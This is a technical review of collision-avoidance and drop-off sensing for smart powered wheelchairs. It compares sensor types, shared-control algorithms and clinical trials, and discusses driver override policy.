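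In *A New Collision Avoidance System for Smart Wheelchairs Using Deep Learning*, Haddad, Sanders and colleagues describe a separate design with three fixed sensors facing left, ahead and right. They trained a neural network to choose a direction such as "forward" or "spin left", using a set of rules to create the training and test examples. The network agreed with the rules in 97.5% of the test cases. The rules would have scored 100%, so this test gives no reason to prefer the network. The system later chose a sensible direction in each of the three situations they tried. They planned clinical tests at Chailey Heritage.

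Small cones are an easy test because their round shape reflects sound back to the sensor, which an angled wall would not. Coats, sloping chair legs, glass at an angle, moving people and a second chair with its own ultrasound are all harder tests. The best algorithm in the machine-learning study also located all six cones in a final demonstration, but six trials are too few to show that a system is reliable. Even if the six cones had been a random sample of real obstacles, a system that misses 39% of real obstacles would locate all six one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that a chair misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a miss.

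## Curbs, glass and table edges that ultrasound misses

A cone of ultrasound aimed straight ahead passes over the edge of a curb and returns no echo, so the software treats the drop as open space. Ultrasound can also miss a smooth wall at an angle or pass under a tabletop. Sensors that use light or radio waves detect some of these hazards, but each has its own weaknesses.

| Sensor | How it works | Sunlight | Rain and dirt | Glass | Black surfaces |
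|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared proximity sensor | Shines infrared light and measures how much comes back | Blinds simple models | Dirt weakens the light or reflects it straight back | Mostly misses it | Detects them late, or not at all if they are thin |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Times the return of a laser beam | Shortens the range of cheap models | Drops and dirt cost some readings; wet ground can reflect the beam away | Reliable only head-on | Shorter range |
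| Radar | Analyses the echo of a radio signal | No effect | Little effect | Weak echo | No effect |
| Stereo camera | Compares the views from two lenses | Glare and deep shadow hide detail | Drops blur the image | Often measures the scene behind the glass | Little detail to compare |
| Depth camera with its own infrared light | Times the light or reads a projected pattern | Often fails outdoors | Drops scatter the light | Mostly misses it | Shorter range |

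### Infrared and ultrasound on one chair

*Sensors and Strategy for Anticollision Function dedicated to Augmented Electric Wheelchair* (Favey, Farcy and colleagues, 2024) describes a French device that combines the two cheapest kinds of sensor. Common infrared sensors fail in sunlight, so the team built one that sends out pulses of increasing strength until it detects a reflection. The strength it needs gives a rough distance, in five steps from under 1 m to over 6 m. A separate detector measures the sunlight so that the sensor can adjust. A black object needs a stronger pulse than a white one, so it seems farther away, while a car's number plate reflects so well that it seems closer.

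The device has three boxes, one on each armrest and one at the back, each with six infrared and three ultrasonic sensors. In a test outdoors at midday, the team drove at 2.2 km/h toward a black pole 5 cm thick. The infrared sensors barely detected it, while the ultrasonic sensors detected it from 1.75 m. When the team turned the chair on the spot beside a smooth white wall, the ultrasonic sensor lost the wall after 35° of rotation, but the infrared sensors never did. Infrared was also better at finding gaps. It detected a 70 cm opening between two panels 3 m away, while the ultrasonic readings were unstable.

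The chair began to slow noticeably about 0.7 s after the first detection. In that time it travels 0.43 m at 2.2 km/h and 1.2 m at 6 km/h. Braking from 6 km/h adds 0.93 m, for a total of 2.1 m, which is more than the 1.75 m at which the sensors detected the pole. The device therefore suits slow driving. It never stops the chair completely, so that the driver can still reach a lift button or a table. In the test, the chair touched the pole at 0.3 km/h. The device doesn't detect small objects on the ground or anything at head height.

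### What a lidar measures, and what the AVD tests showed

A lidar sweeps a narrow laser beam and measures how long the light takes to return. Light covers a metre and back in under 7 billionths of a second, which is hard to time cheaply, so many sensors make the light flicker and measure how far the returning flicker lags behind:

d = c·Δφ/(4π·f)

Here c is the speed of light, Δφ is the lag in radians, and f is the flicker frequency. At 10 million flickers a second, an object 1.5 m away produces a lag of 0.63 radians, or 36°.

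*Mechatronic Anticollision System for Electric Wheelchairs Based on a Time-of-Flight Sensor* (Szaj, Wanic and colleagues, 2025) describes a time-of-flight sensor mounted on a small motor. The sensor began to give many wrong readings at about 3 m when aimed at matte black. That range is enough for a chair moving at 6 km/h, which needs 1.4 m plus a margin, but not for one at 10 km/h, which needs 3.4 m. The sensor covers a band 12.4° high, or 22 cm at 1 m, so from the armrest it can miss both a curb and a shelf. It took up to 0.32 s to make a full turn, during which a chair at 6 km/h moves half a metre. Szaj and colleagues kept the chair still for these tests and have not yet tested glass or strong sunlight.

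Most cheap lidars scan a single flat slice, including the one on AVD, the remotely driven prototype. Chandra and colleagues warn that it cannot detect drop-offs below the slice or overhangs above it. At a table, it would find only the legs. Tilting the scanner up and down covers more height but takes longer. An earlier design by Szaj's group needed 0.8 to 1.6 s to scan eight slices, and a chair moving at 6 km/h would travel 1.3 to 2.7 m in that time.

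Chandra and colleagues made 2,025 scans with AVD's lidar in clear air, water mist and dust, and with a thin film over the opening. They placed five kinds of object in front of it and counted how many readings across the 60° ahead returned any distance. In clear air 77% did. With the film 59% did, or 76.6% of the clear-air figure, compared with 95.9% in mist and 92.6% in dust. Of the five objects, crinkled foil reduced the readings most, to 63.9% of the number obtained with no test object present.

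These percentages show that the scanner keeps producing data when it is dirty, but not that it detects obstacles. The obstacle check was positive in all 1,878 scans with a test object, but walls and furniture also triggered it in all 147 scans without one, so a program that always reported an obstacle would have done equally well. The tests used only one scanner at one indoor site, so they did not cover rain or direct sun.

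### Glass doors and walls

More than 90% of the light that reaches a glass wall passes through it, according to *TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024). A lidar gets a strong return only from the spot where its beam meets the glass at a right angle. Elsewhere, the scanner may measure the furniture behind the glass and leave the glass off the map.

Weerakoon and colleagues use that spot to detect glass. Their software looks for a bright patch of readings at the scanner's own height with much weaker readings above and below, then assumes that the glass extends sideways by the robot's radius. In their tests, a small robot reached its goal at least twice as often with this method as with the next best one. Methods based on colour images did worse when the light changed sharply, and they sometimes mistook shiny surfaces for glass, which can leave a robot unable to move.

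*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A neural network finds glass in the camera image, and lidar readings from the frame show where to place it on the map. Across nine sites and 2.1 km of driving, the best version mapped 85% of the glass. The other methods tested mapped at most 61% and wrongly blocked 5 to 17 times as much open space per image. But the best version still missed 15% of the glass, and the software tolerates errors of up to half a metre in a pane's position. An error that large is acceptable in a lobby but could close off a doorway 90 cm wide.

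An ultrasonic sensor is an inexpensive complement to a depth camera for detecting glass. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a method that uses a depth camera to find the solid parts of an object and an ultrasonic sensor to measure the distance to its transparent part, then fills in the surface between. Weerakoon and colleagues consider ultrasound too short-ranged for avoiding collisions, but this limit matters less indoors because a wheelchair at 6 km/h needs only about 2 m of range.

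### Stereo cameras, radar and table edges

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object appears in different places in the two images. The distance to the object is Z = f·B/s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the space between the lenses and s is the shift between the images in pixels. With f = 400 and B = 5 cm, an object 1 m away shifts by 20 pixels and one 3.5 m away by fewer than 6. If the software misjudges the shift by a quarter of a pixel, the distance is wrong by about 1 cm at 1 m but 15 cm at 3.5 m.

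The software must also find the same point in both images, which is hard on a blank wall. An infrared projector can add a pattern of dots. Sunlight washes the dots out, but the ground outdoors usually has enough texture of its own.

Radar sends out radio waves, usually with a steadily rising frequency, and the difference in frequency between the outgoing signal and its echo gives the distance. Fog, darkness and a film of dirt barely affect it. Metal and the human body return strong echoes, while dry wood, thin plastic and cloth return weak ones. A small radar also locates objects less precisely than a lidar does.

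The American company LUCI sells an add-on for powered wheelchairs that combines stereo cameras, an infrared projector, radar, ultrasound and inertial sensors. In a safety report, LUCI (2021) gives the radar's range as more than 6 m. The system can detect hard objects from 3 cm across and soft ones from 6 cm, up to 3.5 m ahead. LUCI warns that it may miss a cable or a fast-moving object crossing the chair's path.

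LUCI's system deliberately ignores obstacles higher than the chair's motorised base so that the driver can pull up to a desk. The driver's knees, hands or face can therefore still hit a table edge. The company suggests putting a box under the table if the driver wants the chair to stop in the same place each time. LUCI notes that raising the seat also raises the sensors, which makes the system worse at detecting low objects such as parking blocks.

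### Seeing an edge before the wheels reach it

To detect a curb or staircase from the top, the chair has to measure the ground. A sensor pointed down and ahead measures a known distance on a flat floor, so a longer reading means the floor has dropped. The beam of a horizontally scanning laser passes over the stairs, as *Real-Time Freespace Segmentation on Autonomous Robots for Detection of Obstacles and Drop-Offs* (Singhani, 2019) illustrates with a robot at the top of a staircase.

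*Development of a New Negative Obstacle Sensor for Augmented Electric Wheelchair* describes a sensor the French team had earlier built for this purpose. Three red lasers project spots on the ground, and a camera 15 mm to the side records their positions. As the ground gets farther away, each spot shifts in the image by one pixel for about every 1.5 cm. The sensor sits on the armrest and looks about 1 m ahead. The beam travels about 1.2 m to reach a flat floor, so the sensor must be about √(1.2² − 1.0²) ≈ 0.66 m above it.

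Aiming the sensor farther ahead allows a higher speed but makes the beam shallower. A beam that drops H metres over a forward distance of D metres drops only w·H/D metres across a hole w metres wide before it hits the far side, so the sensor cannot measure any deeper than that. A shallow beam is also more sensitive to the chair's own movements. If the front of the chair rises by 1°, the floor appears to drop by about 0.017·D metres. The table applies these formulas to a sensor 0.66 m high. Its speeds come from the stopping formula, with a 0.3 s delay, braking at 1.5 m/s² and no margin.

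| Distance ahead | Highest speed | Beam's angle below horizontal | Depth it can measure in a 20 cm wide hole | Apparent drop from 1° of pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 4.8 km/h | 33° | 13 cm | 2 cm |
| 1.4 m | 6 km/h | 25° | 9 cm | 2 cm |
| 2.0 m | 7.3 km/h | 18° | 7 cm | 3 cm |
| 3.4 m | 10 km/h | 11° | 4 cm | 6 cm |

The first row agrees well with the team's figures. They chose the position to measure holes up to 14 cm deep and 20 cm wide. Their braking tests suggested that 1 m was enough up to about 5 km/h, but they limited the chair to 3 km/h for safety. In the last row, 1° of pitch looks like a 6 cm step, close to the 8 or 9 cm that many chairs can safely descend, so a fast chair needs an inertial sensor to correct for pitch.

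A ramp also makes the floor fall away, but gradually. The software compares the average of the last three readings with the average of the three before them, which takes about 0.1 s, and reports a drop-off if the difference exceeds a threshold. At 3 km/h, a 6° ramp lowers the spot by about 1 cm in that time, while a curb lowers it by the curb's full height. But the chair had no speed sensor. By the same geometry, a dangerous 20° bank approached at 0.5 km/h also lowers the spot by about 1 cm in that time. Measuring wheel speed would let the software calculate the actual slope.

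The laser spot is harder for the camera to detect on dark ground. On light ground indoors, the spot was five times as bright as its surroundings, but on dark ground in full sun it was only 23% brighter. The readings become random if the camera loses the spot, if the ground is too far away, as at the top of a staircase, or if a wall is too close. The software then checks the horizontal infrared and ultrasonic sensors. If they detect nothing nearby, it assumes there is a drop and blocks movement in that direction, so a black floor tile on which the camera loses the spot would cause a false stop. If they detect something close, the software lets the chair creep forward. This could be dangerous at the top of a staircase, where the sensors might detect a person on the first step as a nearby obstacle.

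Six people with different disabilities tried the French system. A young man who was nearly blind used it daily, including for three weeks at a campsite he knew well. Another driver found the 3 km/h limit too frustrating. The team did not count missed drop-offs or false stops, so the trials do not show how reliable the sensor is.

Other robots have the same difficulty with missing readings. *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) describes systems that infer a hole wherever the lidar gets no return. In *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020), a robot had to get close to a downward slope to estimate its steepness, then needed seconds to update its map. During testing, the robot often ended up on slopes where it could only slide. A wheelchair should treat unknown ground as a drop until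 it has a clear reading.

In *Assisting power wheelchair driving on a sidewalk* (2018), Devigne, Pasteau and colleagues showed in simulations and one experiment that a chair can slow progressively as it nears a curb edge. LUCI has published more extensive figures from tests in which it drove chairs at a 15 cm curb forward, in reverse and while turning, at up to 5.6 km/h. It reported that the protection was over 99% effective over more than 250 attempts with each chair model. The curb had a clean right-angled edge, and LUCI did not test at 10 km/h. LUCI warns that speed or a slope can carry the chair over an edge it has already detected, because the system does not brake hard.

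LUCI says its cameras can mistake carpet patterns, tiles and shadows for an edge, and that polished floors cause glare. It also says the system may take mud, snow or water for solid ground. This error is more dangerous than a false stop. To count false stops, the company drove four chair models through 58 everyday situations each. It lists nine unexpected uses of the override in the 232 runs, or 4%. Five were in the 16 runs into or out of an accessible van, perhaps because a van's ramp has a drop on each side.

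### When two sensors fail together

Two sensors provide redundancy only if each can detect the same obstacle on its own. In the French tests, only ultrasound reliably found the thin black pole and only infrared kept track of the angled wall. Together they cover both obstacles, but if either sensor fails, the chair can miss obstacles that only that sensor could detect.

Even when both sensors can detect an obstacle, the benefit of using two depends on their failures being unrelated. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, they miss the same obstacle about one time in 900, roughly eleven times as often.

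Sensors can fail together because of physics or because of the chair's design. Infrared sensors, lidars and cameras all use light, so glass can defeat all three. Ultrasound helps detect a glass door straight ahead, but lidar and ultrasound both get their best return head-on, so both can miss a glass wall at a shallow angle to the chair's path. A coat hung over one of the French armrest boxes would cover nine sensors. AVD's sensors all depend on one power supply and one computer, so they could fail together, even though the loose wire disrupted only one of them.

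The software also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If the chair stops when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but makes more false stops, about two per kilometre if each sensor causes one. If it stops only when both sensors detect an obstacle, most of the false stops disappear, but it misses nearly 2 obstacles in 100 if each sensor misses 1 in 100. Near a staircase, a chair could stop when either sensor detects an obstacle. Elsewhere, it could slow down when one sensor detects an obstacle and stop only if the second detects it too.

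A sensor failure is easier to handle when the system detects it. LUCI says its system stops the chair and alerts the driver when sensor data are corrupt or missing, but stopping is riskier in a road than at home.

### What learned recognition adds

Distance sensors measure how far away an object is but can't identify it. A neural network trained on labelled images can recognise a person, a staircase or a glass door, so the chair can leave more room for a child than for a wall. The wheelchair in *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses two depth cameras and a network to find pedestrians, then estimates their speed from successive positions. The estimated positions were usually within 10 cm of the true ones and at worst about 18 cm off.

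But the researchers set this network to report only people, so it would not report a dog or a ladder. A network can also miss objects of the kind it is set to report. The network that Guo and colleagues run on their robot found 92% of the glass in one set of test images and 83% in another. Test scores do not guarantee the same performance in use, because no test can include every floor, coat and lighting condition that a wheelchair will encounter.

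*Perception Simplex* (2022) calculates in advance the limits of a simpler geometric check, in which software identifies an obstacle from the angles between neighbouring readings of a lidar with several stacked beams. As an illustration, suppose that the beams are 2° apart and the software needs two of them to hit the obstacle. Neighbouring beams are 5 cm apart at 1.4 m and 12 cm apart at 3.4 m, so an upright obstacle is certain to be hit twice only if it is at least 10 cm tall at 1.4 m or 24 cm tall at 3.4 m. The calculation assumes that the surface reflects enough light, so it doesn't cover glass.

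The safest arrangement is therefore to let the network slow or stop the chair, but not cancel a stop that the distance sensors have triggered. Letting it cancel stops would prevent many false ones, for instance at black floor tiles. But if the network misclassified a dark stairwell as a tile, the chair would drive down the stairs.

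## Sharing control with the driver, and what trials show

When a sensor detects an obstacle, the chair can respond with anything from a beep to a change of course. As the software takes over more of the driving, the driver needs less skill, but the chair more often does something the driver did not ask for.

### Six ways to respond to an obstacle

Suppose a driver is heading for a doorpost. The table lists six responses in order of how much control the software takes.

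| Response | What the chair does | What the driver must still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Beeps, lights a lamp or vibrates | React in time and steer away | One second of reaction time costs 1.7 m at 6 km/h |
| Scale the speed | Slows as the post gets closer | Steer past the post | Slow going in crowds and small rooms |
| Stop | Halts before the post | Work out how to get clear | The driver may get stuck |
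| Block one direction | Ignores commands toward the post but accepts others | Find the open direction | A driver who doesn't understand the block may keep pushing |
| Steer around | Bends the path toward the opening | Keep pushing toward the goal | The chair may turn when the driver didn't mean to |
| Drive the route | Follows a whole path to a destination | Choose the destination and be able to stop | Needs a map or a marked track |

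Most products combine several of these. Lange (2022), in *Making Power Wheelchairs Smarter*, sorts the products on sale using a scale written by LUCI, which makes a sensor add-on. Level 0 products only warn the driver, using sensors or a backup camera. They include Braze Mobility's ultrasonic sensors and Adaptive Switch Labs' light sensors, which sound an alert at a set distance between 10 and 60 cm. LUCI puts its own system at level 2 because it slows the chair and blocks directions of travel. The scale describes the blocking as help with steering, but the system does not turn the chair by itself. No product on the list did emergency stops alone, and none reached levels 4 and 5, where the chair drives itself.

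The Smile Smart System, at level 3, follows tape on the floor while the driver starts and stops it with a switch. Some chairs outside the list find their own way, mainly to carry passengers. *Safety and feasibility of in-hospital autonomous transportation using a driverless mobility* describes a WHILL chair that carried 51 hospital patients in early 2022 and then returned empty to its starting point. The researchers chose people who could barely walk and excluded those who could not walk at all and regularly used a wheelchair. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who depend on a powered chair every day.

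### How one steering method works

LUCI's system divides joystick directions into eight zones, and it divides the chair's surroundings in the same way. Ten times a second, it calculates the strongest forward and turning commands it will allow in each zone. If the driver pushes harder than that, the system sends the chair the limit instead. A low limit slows the chair, and a limit of zero blocks that direction.

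Loke, Goh and colleagues, in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, add steering to these limits. Their program, REACT, repeats the following steps 40 times a second:

1. It splits the driver's command into a direction and a strength.
2. It looks up the limit for that direction and averages the ten latest values, so that one bad reading doesn't jerk the chair sideways.
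3. If the command is within the averaged limit, or the limit is still fairly high, the command passes unchanged to LUCI's system, which may slow the chair. What counts as "fairly high" depends on the chair's speed, so steering begins sooner in a fast chair.
4. Otherwise the program considers 21 directions spread evenly over 120°, centred on the driver's own direction. That is one every 6°.
5. It scores each direction as 1.25 × the limit there − 50 × the angle away from the driver's direction, in radians.
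6. It sends the chair in the best-scoring direction, at the driver's strength or the limit, whichever is lower.

The published formula adds the angle term, which would reward turning away from where the driver wants to go. Loke and colleagues describe the opposite, so they probably meant to subtract the term.

Suppose the driver pushes straight ahead at the full strength of 100, toward the right-hand doorpost. The limit is 10 straight ahead, 60 to the front left and 0 to the front right. The zones are equally wide, so the front one extends 22.5° to each side. Going straight scores 1.25 × 10 = 12.5. The nearest direction in the front-left zone is 24° away, or 0.42 radians, and scores 75 − 21 = 54. Turning 30° scores 49. The chair therefore steers 24° left at a strength of 60.

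If the limit straight ahead were 40, going straight would score 50 and the program would still choose the turn. Once engaged, the program steers away from the driver's line for a modest gain in permitted speed. Loke and colleagues acknowledge that their weights can redirect the chair aggressively.

REACT responds only to the current command and limits, while other methods predict where the chair is going. The dynamic window approach, common in robotics, calculates where the chair would go at different combinations of forward and turning speed that the motors could reach in the next moment. It then picks a combination that keeps the chair clear of obstacles and, in a driving assistant, stays close to the driver's command.

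*Smart Wheelchair with Semi- and Fully Autonomous Navigation* (Mandel, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair developed at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The chair calculates a safety zone around itself from its outline, its current speed, the new command and the uncertainty in the speed. If an obstacle lies inside the zone, the chair steers toward the free side, or stops in time if it can't. The newer version stacks several zones, one for each height, so that it can check a tabletop against the parts of the chair that would hit it.

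A chair that knows the destination can also blend the path its software has planned with the path the driver is steering. In *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the chair aims for a weighted average of the two and avoids obstacles along the way. The driver's weight depends on k, the number of joystick signals within a short period. The printed formula, 1 − e^k, is negative for any positive k, so it is probably missing a minus sign. With 1 − e^(−k), one signal gives the driver 63% of the weight and three give 95%.

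### Why doorways are hard

A chair 0.65 m wide in a doorway 0.80 m wide has 7.5 cm of clearance on each side if the driver centres it. If the chair points 4° off line, it drifts 7 cm sideways for every metre it travels. Turning early uses up the clearance faster. With footrests 0.6 m ahead of the drive wheels, a 10° turn swings them 10 cm to the side.

Ordinary safety margins don't fit into that gap. Software that keeps the chair 10 cm from every obstacle needs an opening of 0.85 m, so it will not let the chair through the door. With a margin of 5 cm, the chair fits, but only 2.5 cm is left on each side for errors in steering and measurement. Sideways warning sensors set to their shortest distance of 10 cm would sound on both sides all the way through.

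The software has to treat a doorway differently from a wall, for example by accepting a smaller margin at very low speed. At 1 km/h, the chair has one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 6 km/h, so a scrape damages paint and perhaps knuckles. But the software must first recognise the two doorposts as a doorway, and a wide ultrasonic beam can make them look like a continuous wall.

### The early trials

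Most trials published before 2021 were very small. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, from 2013, is now mainly of historical interest, but few researchers have since tested a smart wheelchair with this group, the people care homes most often refuse powered wheelchairs. When the chair's stereo camera detected something within 70 cm, the chair blocked forward-left, forward or forward-right movement. If the chair stood still for about two seconds, a voice suggested a direction, such as "try turning left".

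The researchers first drove the chair 20 times each at a wall, a walker, a cane, a standing person and a person who stepped in front of it. It stopped every time, and it did not stop in any of 20 runs with nothing in the way. With 100 stops in 100 runs, the miss rate could still be up to 3%. The chair moved at only 0.16 m/s, or 0.6 km/h. The camera sat 30 cm behind the tips of the footrests, which leaves 40 cm to stop in. With a 0.3 s delay and braking at 1.5 m/s², that is enough at speeds up to about 2.6 km/h.

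Five residents of a long-term care institution then enrolled, and two finished. Each drove an obstacle course five times with the system and five times without it, with the two phases in random order. A 69-year-old with mild impairment made 1 of 10 right turns without a collision when driving without the system, and all 10 with it. Collision-free left turns fell from 8 of 10 to 7. The other participant, aged 62 and moderately impaired, had 10 of 10 collision-free straight stretches with the system, up from 7. Both rated the driving as less demanding with the system, but neither finished the course faster on average. They followed 76.5% and 56.4% of the spoken suggestions, respectively.

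The camera faced forward, so the system could not prevent collisions at the sides or rear. The trial had two participants, so it shows that the idea can work for someone with dementia but gives little evidence of how often it would.

### The SWADAPT trials in Rennes

The French trial *SWADAPT1*, run in 2019 and published in 2021, is larger and better controlled. Its module used infrared and ultrasonic sensors to stop the chair about 15 cm from an obstacle straight ahead and to steer the chair along an obstacle it approached at an angle. The chair stopped whenever the driver let go of the joystick.

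Twenty-three experienced drivers with neurological conditions drove three courses of increasing difficulty. On each course, they made three runs with the module on and three with it off, in random order. Neither the drivers nor the two occupational therapists who counted collisions knew when the module was on, although the drivers could probably feel it working. Passages on the hardest course were 0.75 to 1.10 m wide and the chair was 0.62 m wide, so the narrowest passage left 6.5 cm of clearance on each side.

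On the hardest course, the average number of collisions per driver fell from 2.0 to 0.65 with the module, and the share of drivers who had any fell from 61% to 39%. There were too few collisions on the two easier courses to show a difference. In the published counts for the hardest course, 11 drivers had fewer collisions with the module, 7 had the same number and 5 had more. Four of those five had not hit anything without it. One or two extra collisions could be due to chance, or to the module moving the chair off a path that a skilled driver had judged correctly.

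Although the paper's summary states that the module did not reduce speed, drivers using it took 178.8 s instead of 173.5 s on the hardest course, a statistically significant increase of about 3%. A delay that small would bother few drivers. Mental workload, driving skill scores and satisfaction did not change measurably.

The team excluded people who had trouble driving safely, so that nobody would lose control if the module failed. That made sense for a first trial, but it left out the people the module is meant for. INSA Rennes' *Smart power wheelchair* reports that a later trial, published in 2023, found the module suitable for improving the safety of drivers with difficulties. The SWADAPT1 module could not detect drop-offs. Veeva's *Evaluation of a robotic assistance module against positive and negative obstacles* reports that a third trial, SWADAPT3, includes drop-offs.

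### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues had 21 people without disabilities travel along a 25 m corridor containing eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. Each person made two runs by joystick, then two with the chair driving itself, then two with shared control.

| | Joystick only | Chair drives itself | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 42 runs | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
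| Share of time using the joystick | 61% | not applicable | 14% |
| Drivers who liked it best | 6 | 0 | 15 |

In self-driving mode the wheelchair hit something almost four times per run, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the software's choice of the shortest path. Shared control had far fewer collisions, but its advantage over the plain joystick, 18 collisions against 27, was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). The fixed order of the modes also favoured shared control, because all but one of the participants had never used a wheelchair, and by the last mode they had already been through the corridor four times.

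Several drivers complained of a lag between moving the joystick and the chair responding, which led them to overcorrect. People already familiar with joysticks or wheelchairs tended to prefer plain manual driving. Experienced wheelchair users might well share that preference, but none had taken part by the time of publication.

In a 2026 trial, Loke and colleagues tested four people who drive powered wheelchairs every day. Each drove the researchers' chair in a hospital space while ordinary therapy sessions were going on. Their tasks included doorways, ramps, lifts, a van simulator and reversing, which they did with no assistance, with LUCI's system, and with LUCI's system plus REACT. Assistance increased step by step on the first driving visit, and the order varied after that. One driver had to drop out after a single driving visit because the chair could not provide the seating he needed.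 The table gives the safety incidents for the other three, which are collisions, potentially dangerous drop-offs, and emergency stops by the researchers.

| Driver | Input | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI + REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65, ALS (a progressive nerve disease) | Joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 64, high spinal cord injury | Sip-and-puff tube | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 29, cerebral palsy, impaired vision and hearing | Joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 |
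| Total | | 52 | 16 | 12 |

LUCI's system cut the total number of incidents by 69%, but one driver accounted for 29 of the 36 incidents eliminated, and the best driver hardly benefited. Adding steering assistance helped the man who used a sip-and-puff tube, who could not make fine corrections himself. The man with impaired vision had more incidents with it than with LUCI alone. He rated his own performance highest when the steering was on, but said he would do the tasks less often that way. Loke and colleagues suspect that the unexpected turns disoriented him, and he later asked for a gentler setting.

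These figures have several weaknesses. The drivers were new to the chair, which may have inflated the number of incidents without assistance. The researchers knew which mode was on when they decided whether to press the emergency stop, and one of them works for LUCI. Still, this is the most informative recent trial, because it compares two kinds of assistance with the same disabled drivers over several days.

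The DFKI chair has been tried with more people but tested less rigorously. In Genoa, 16 people drove it through a building while 36 others walked with it, walked toward it or stood in its way. The drivers' experience of wheelchairs ranged from none to a great deal. While the chair drove itself, they had to keep the joystick pushed or it would stop. Ratings were very favourable, although some found the chair too slow. Mandel and colleagues report that it reliably avoided obstacles, but they give no count of collisions and did not compare it with unaided driving. Their software treats a person like a pillar, and strong sunlight interferes with the chair's depth cameras.

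### LUCI by its maker's account

Everything in this paragraph and the next two comes from the company LUCI. LUCI (2021) claims more than 40,000 hours of testing in chairs since 2018. To test collision avoidance, its staff drive each model at obstacles more than 275 times, varying the angle, speed and settings. LUCI reports that when the system detected a stationary object, it always slowed the chair before any contact, and about 95% of the time it stopped the chair short of the object.

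The 100% figure applies only to detected obstacles, not to any that the sensors missed. A 5% contact rate means about 14 contacts per model. In a harsher test, staff let the chair stop, then moved the joystick aggressively to try to hit the obstacle. The chair stayed clear in about 90% of cases, and the company describes the remaining contacts as minor scrapes.

LUCI also says its system can stop a chair moving at about 6 mph (2.7 m/s) in less than 6 feet (1.8 m). That requires an average deceleration of at least 2 m/s², twice the rate that most able-bodied riders in Jeong's braking study liked least. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the company's warning that the system cannot always brake hard enough to stop a fast-moving chair before an edge.

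Press coverage adds little independent testing. A Fortune journalist (2021) watched Jered Dean, who founded LUCI with his brother, drive toward the edge of a stage with the joystick held forward. The chair stopped a few inches short, but this was a single run by an expert. New Atlas reported a price of US$8,445 before launch.

We can learn more about everyday use from one customer's month of data. Lange, in *Complex Rehab Innovation*, describes Lauren, a 38-year-old with cerebral palsy who used to collide with things several times a day and had tipped over at curbs. In one month with LUCI, her chair logged 571 collision interventions, 17 drop-off interventions and 190 overrides. Lange counts the 571 as collisions avoided, about 19 a day, but any restriction of the chair counts as an intervention, and Lauren would surely have stopped or turned by herself in many of those cases.

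At first she still hit things because the clamp for her communication device stuck out above the sensors, the armrests were wider than the wheels, and one oddly angled corner in her house fell between the sensors' fields of view. After new parts and a software change, she rarely touched anything unless she meant to. She had no injuries or tip-overs during that period, which is encouraging, but the evidence covers one person for some months.

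### False stops, overrides and the right to take a risk

LUCI's 4% figure for false stops is a share of driving situations, not of stops. None of the nine unexpected overrides occurred in the 64 runs inside the home. At 4%, someone who went through 50 comparable situations a day would need about two unexpected overrides. Lauren used about six overrides a day, but some were for the odd corner before the software change or were her choice, since Lange reports that she enjoys taking over. One caregiver said the sensors sometimes left her "stuck" in tight turns.

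A single button on LUCI's dashboard temporarily switches off the protection, and drivers who cannot reach it can use an external switch. In Loke's trial, drivers could also switch off the steering assistance alone. One option turned it back on after 30 seconds, long enough to travel 50 m at 6 km/h. That is acceptable for steering because LUCI's slowing and stopping remain active, but 30 seconds would be far too long to go without drop-off protection.

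There are reasons not to let every driver overrule the software. For some people, a chair without an override is the only powered chair a clinician would approve. Someone with moderate dementia may press the override button without remembering what it does, which makes a staircase as dangerous as it would be without the software. Locking the override restricts that person less than refusing them the chair. Other people's safety matters too. *SWADAPT1* cites an older US analysis in which 7.6% of those hurt in wheelchair accidents were not in the wheelchair. Locking the override may cause needless stops, but these can usually be undone, unlike a fall down a flight of stairs.

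One argument against an assistant that drivers can't overrule is that the software is sometimes wrong, and the driver suffers the consequences. A chair that won't move because of a shadow may leave its driver in the road. Drivers also touch things on purpose, for example to push a door open with the footrests. Adults who walk are free to cross icy pavements and climb ladders, and needing a wheelchair doesn't reduce a person's right to make such choices. An assistant that can't be overruled may also perform worse with able drivers. The 2013 paper on older adults summarises a trial of 18 people with physical or cognitive disabilities in which sharing control was generally more efficient than driving alone, except for people with high cognitive ability, who sometimes resisted the chair's control.

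Much of the disagreement is about how often drivers are wrong to override the chair and how often the chair stops unnecessarily. At Lauren's rate, a driver would make about 2,300 overrides a year. If one in 1,000 (an invented figure) led into a real hazard, that would be two or three dangerous events a year. The earlier example of one false stop per kilometre gave about four false stops a year in the middle of a road. Nobody has published either error rate for real drivers, and the two kinds of event differ in how serious their consequences are.

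A reasonable default is to give every driver who understands it an override that lasts a few seconds and works only at very low speed. Bumps and drop-offs should have separate override buttons, so that a driver who wants to nudge a door open doesn't also switch off protection at the stairs. For someone who does not understand the risk, a clinician could lock the drop-off override and leave the bump override available. That person then needs somebody within reach who can free the chair if it gets stuck.

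### Overtrust and loss of skill

An override is less useful to a driver who has stopped paying attention. If a driver and a chair each miss one drop-off in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one only once in 10,000. If the driver stops looking and relies on the chair, the rate returns to one in 100, the same as before the chair had sensors. LUCI claims more than 99% protection at test curbs, which is about the same rate, so most of the benefit depends on the driver still watching.

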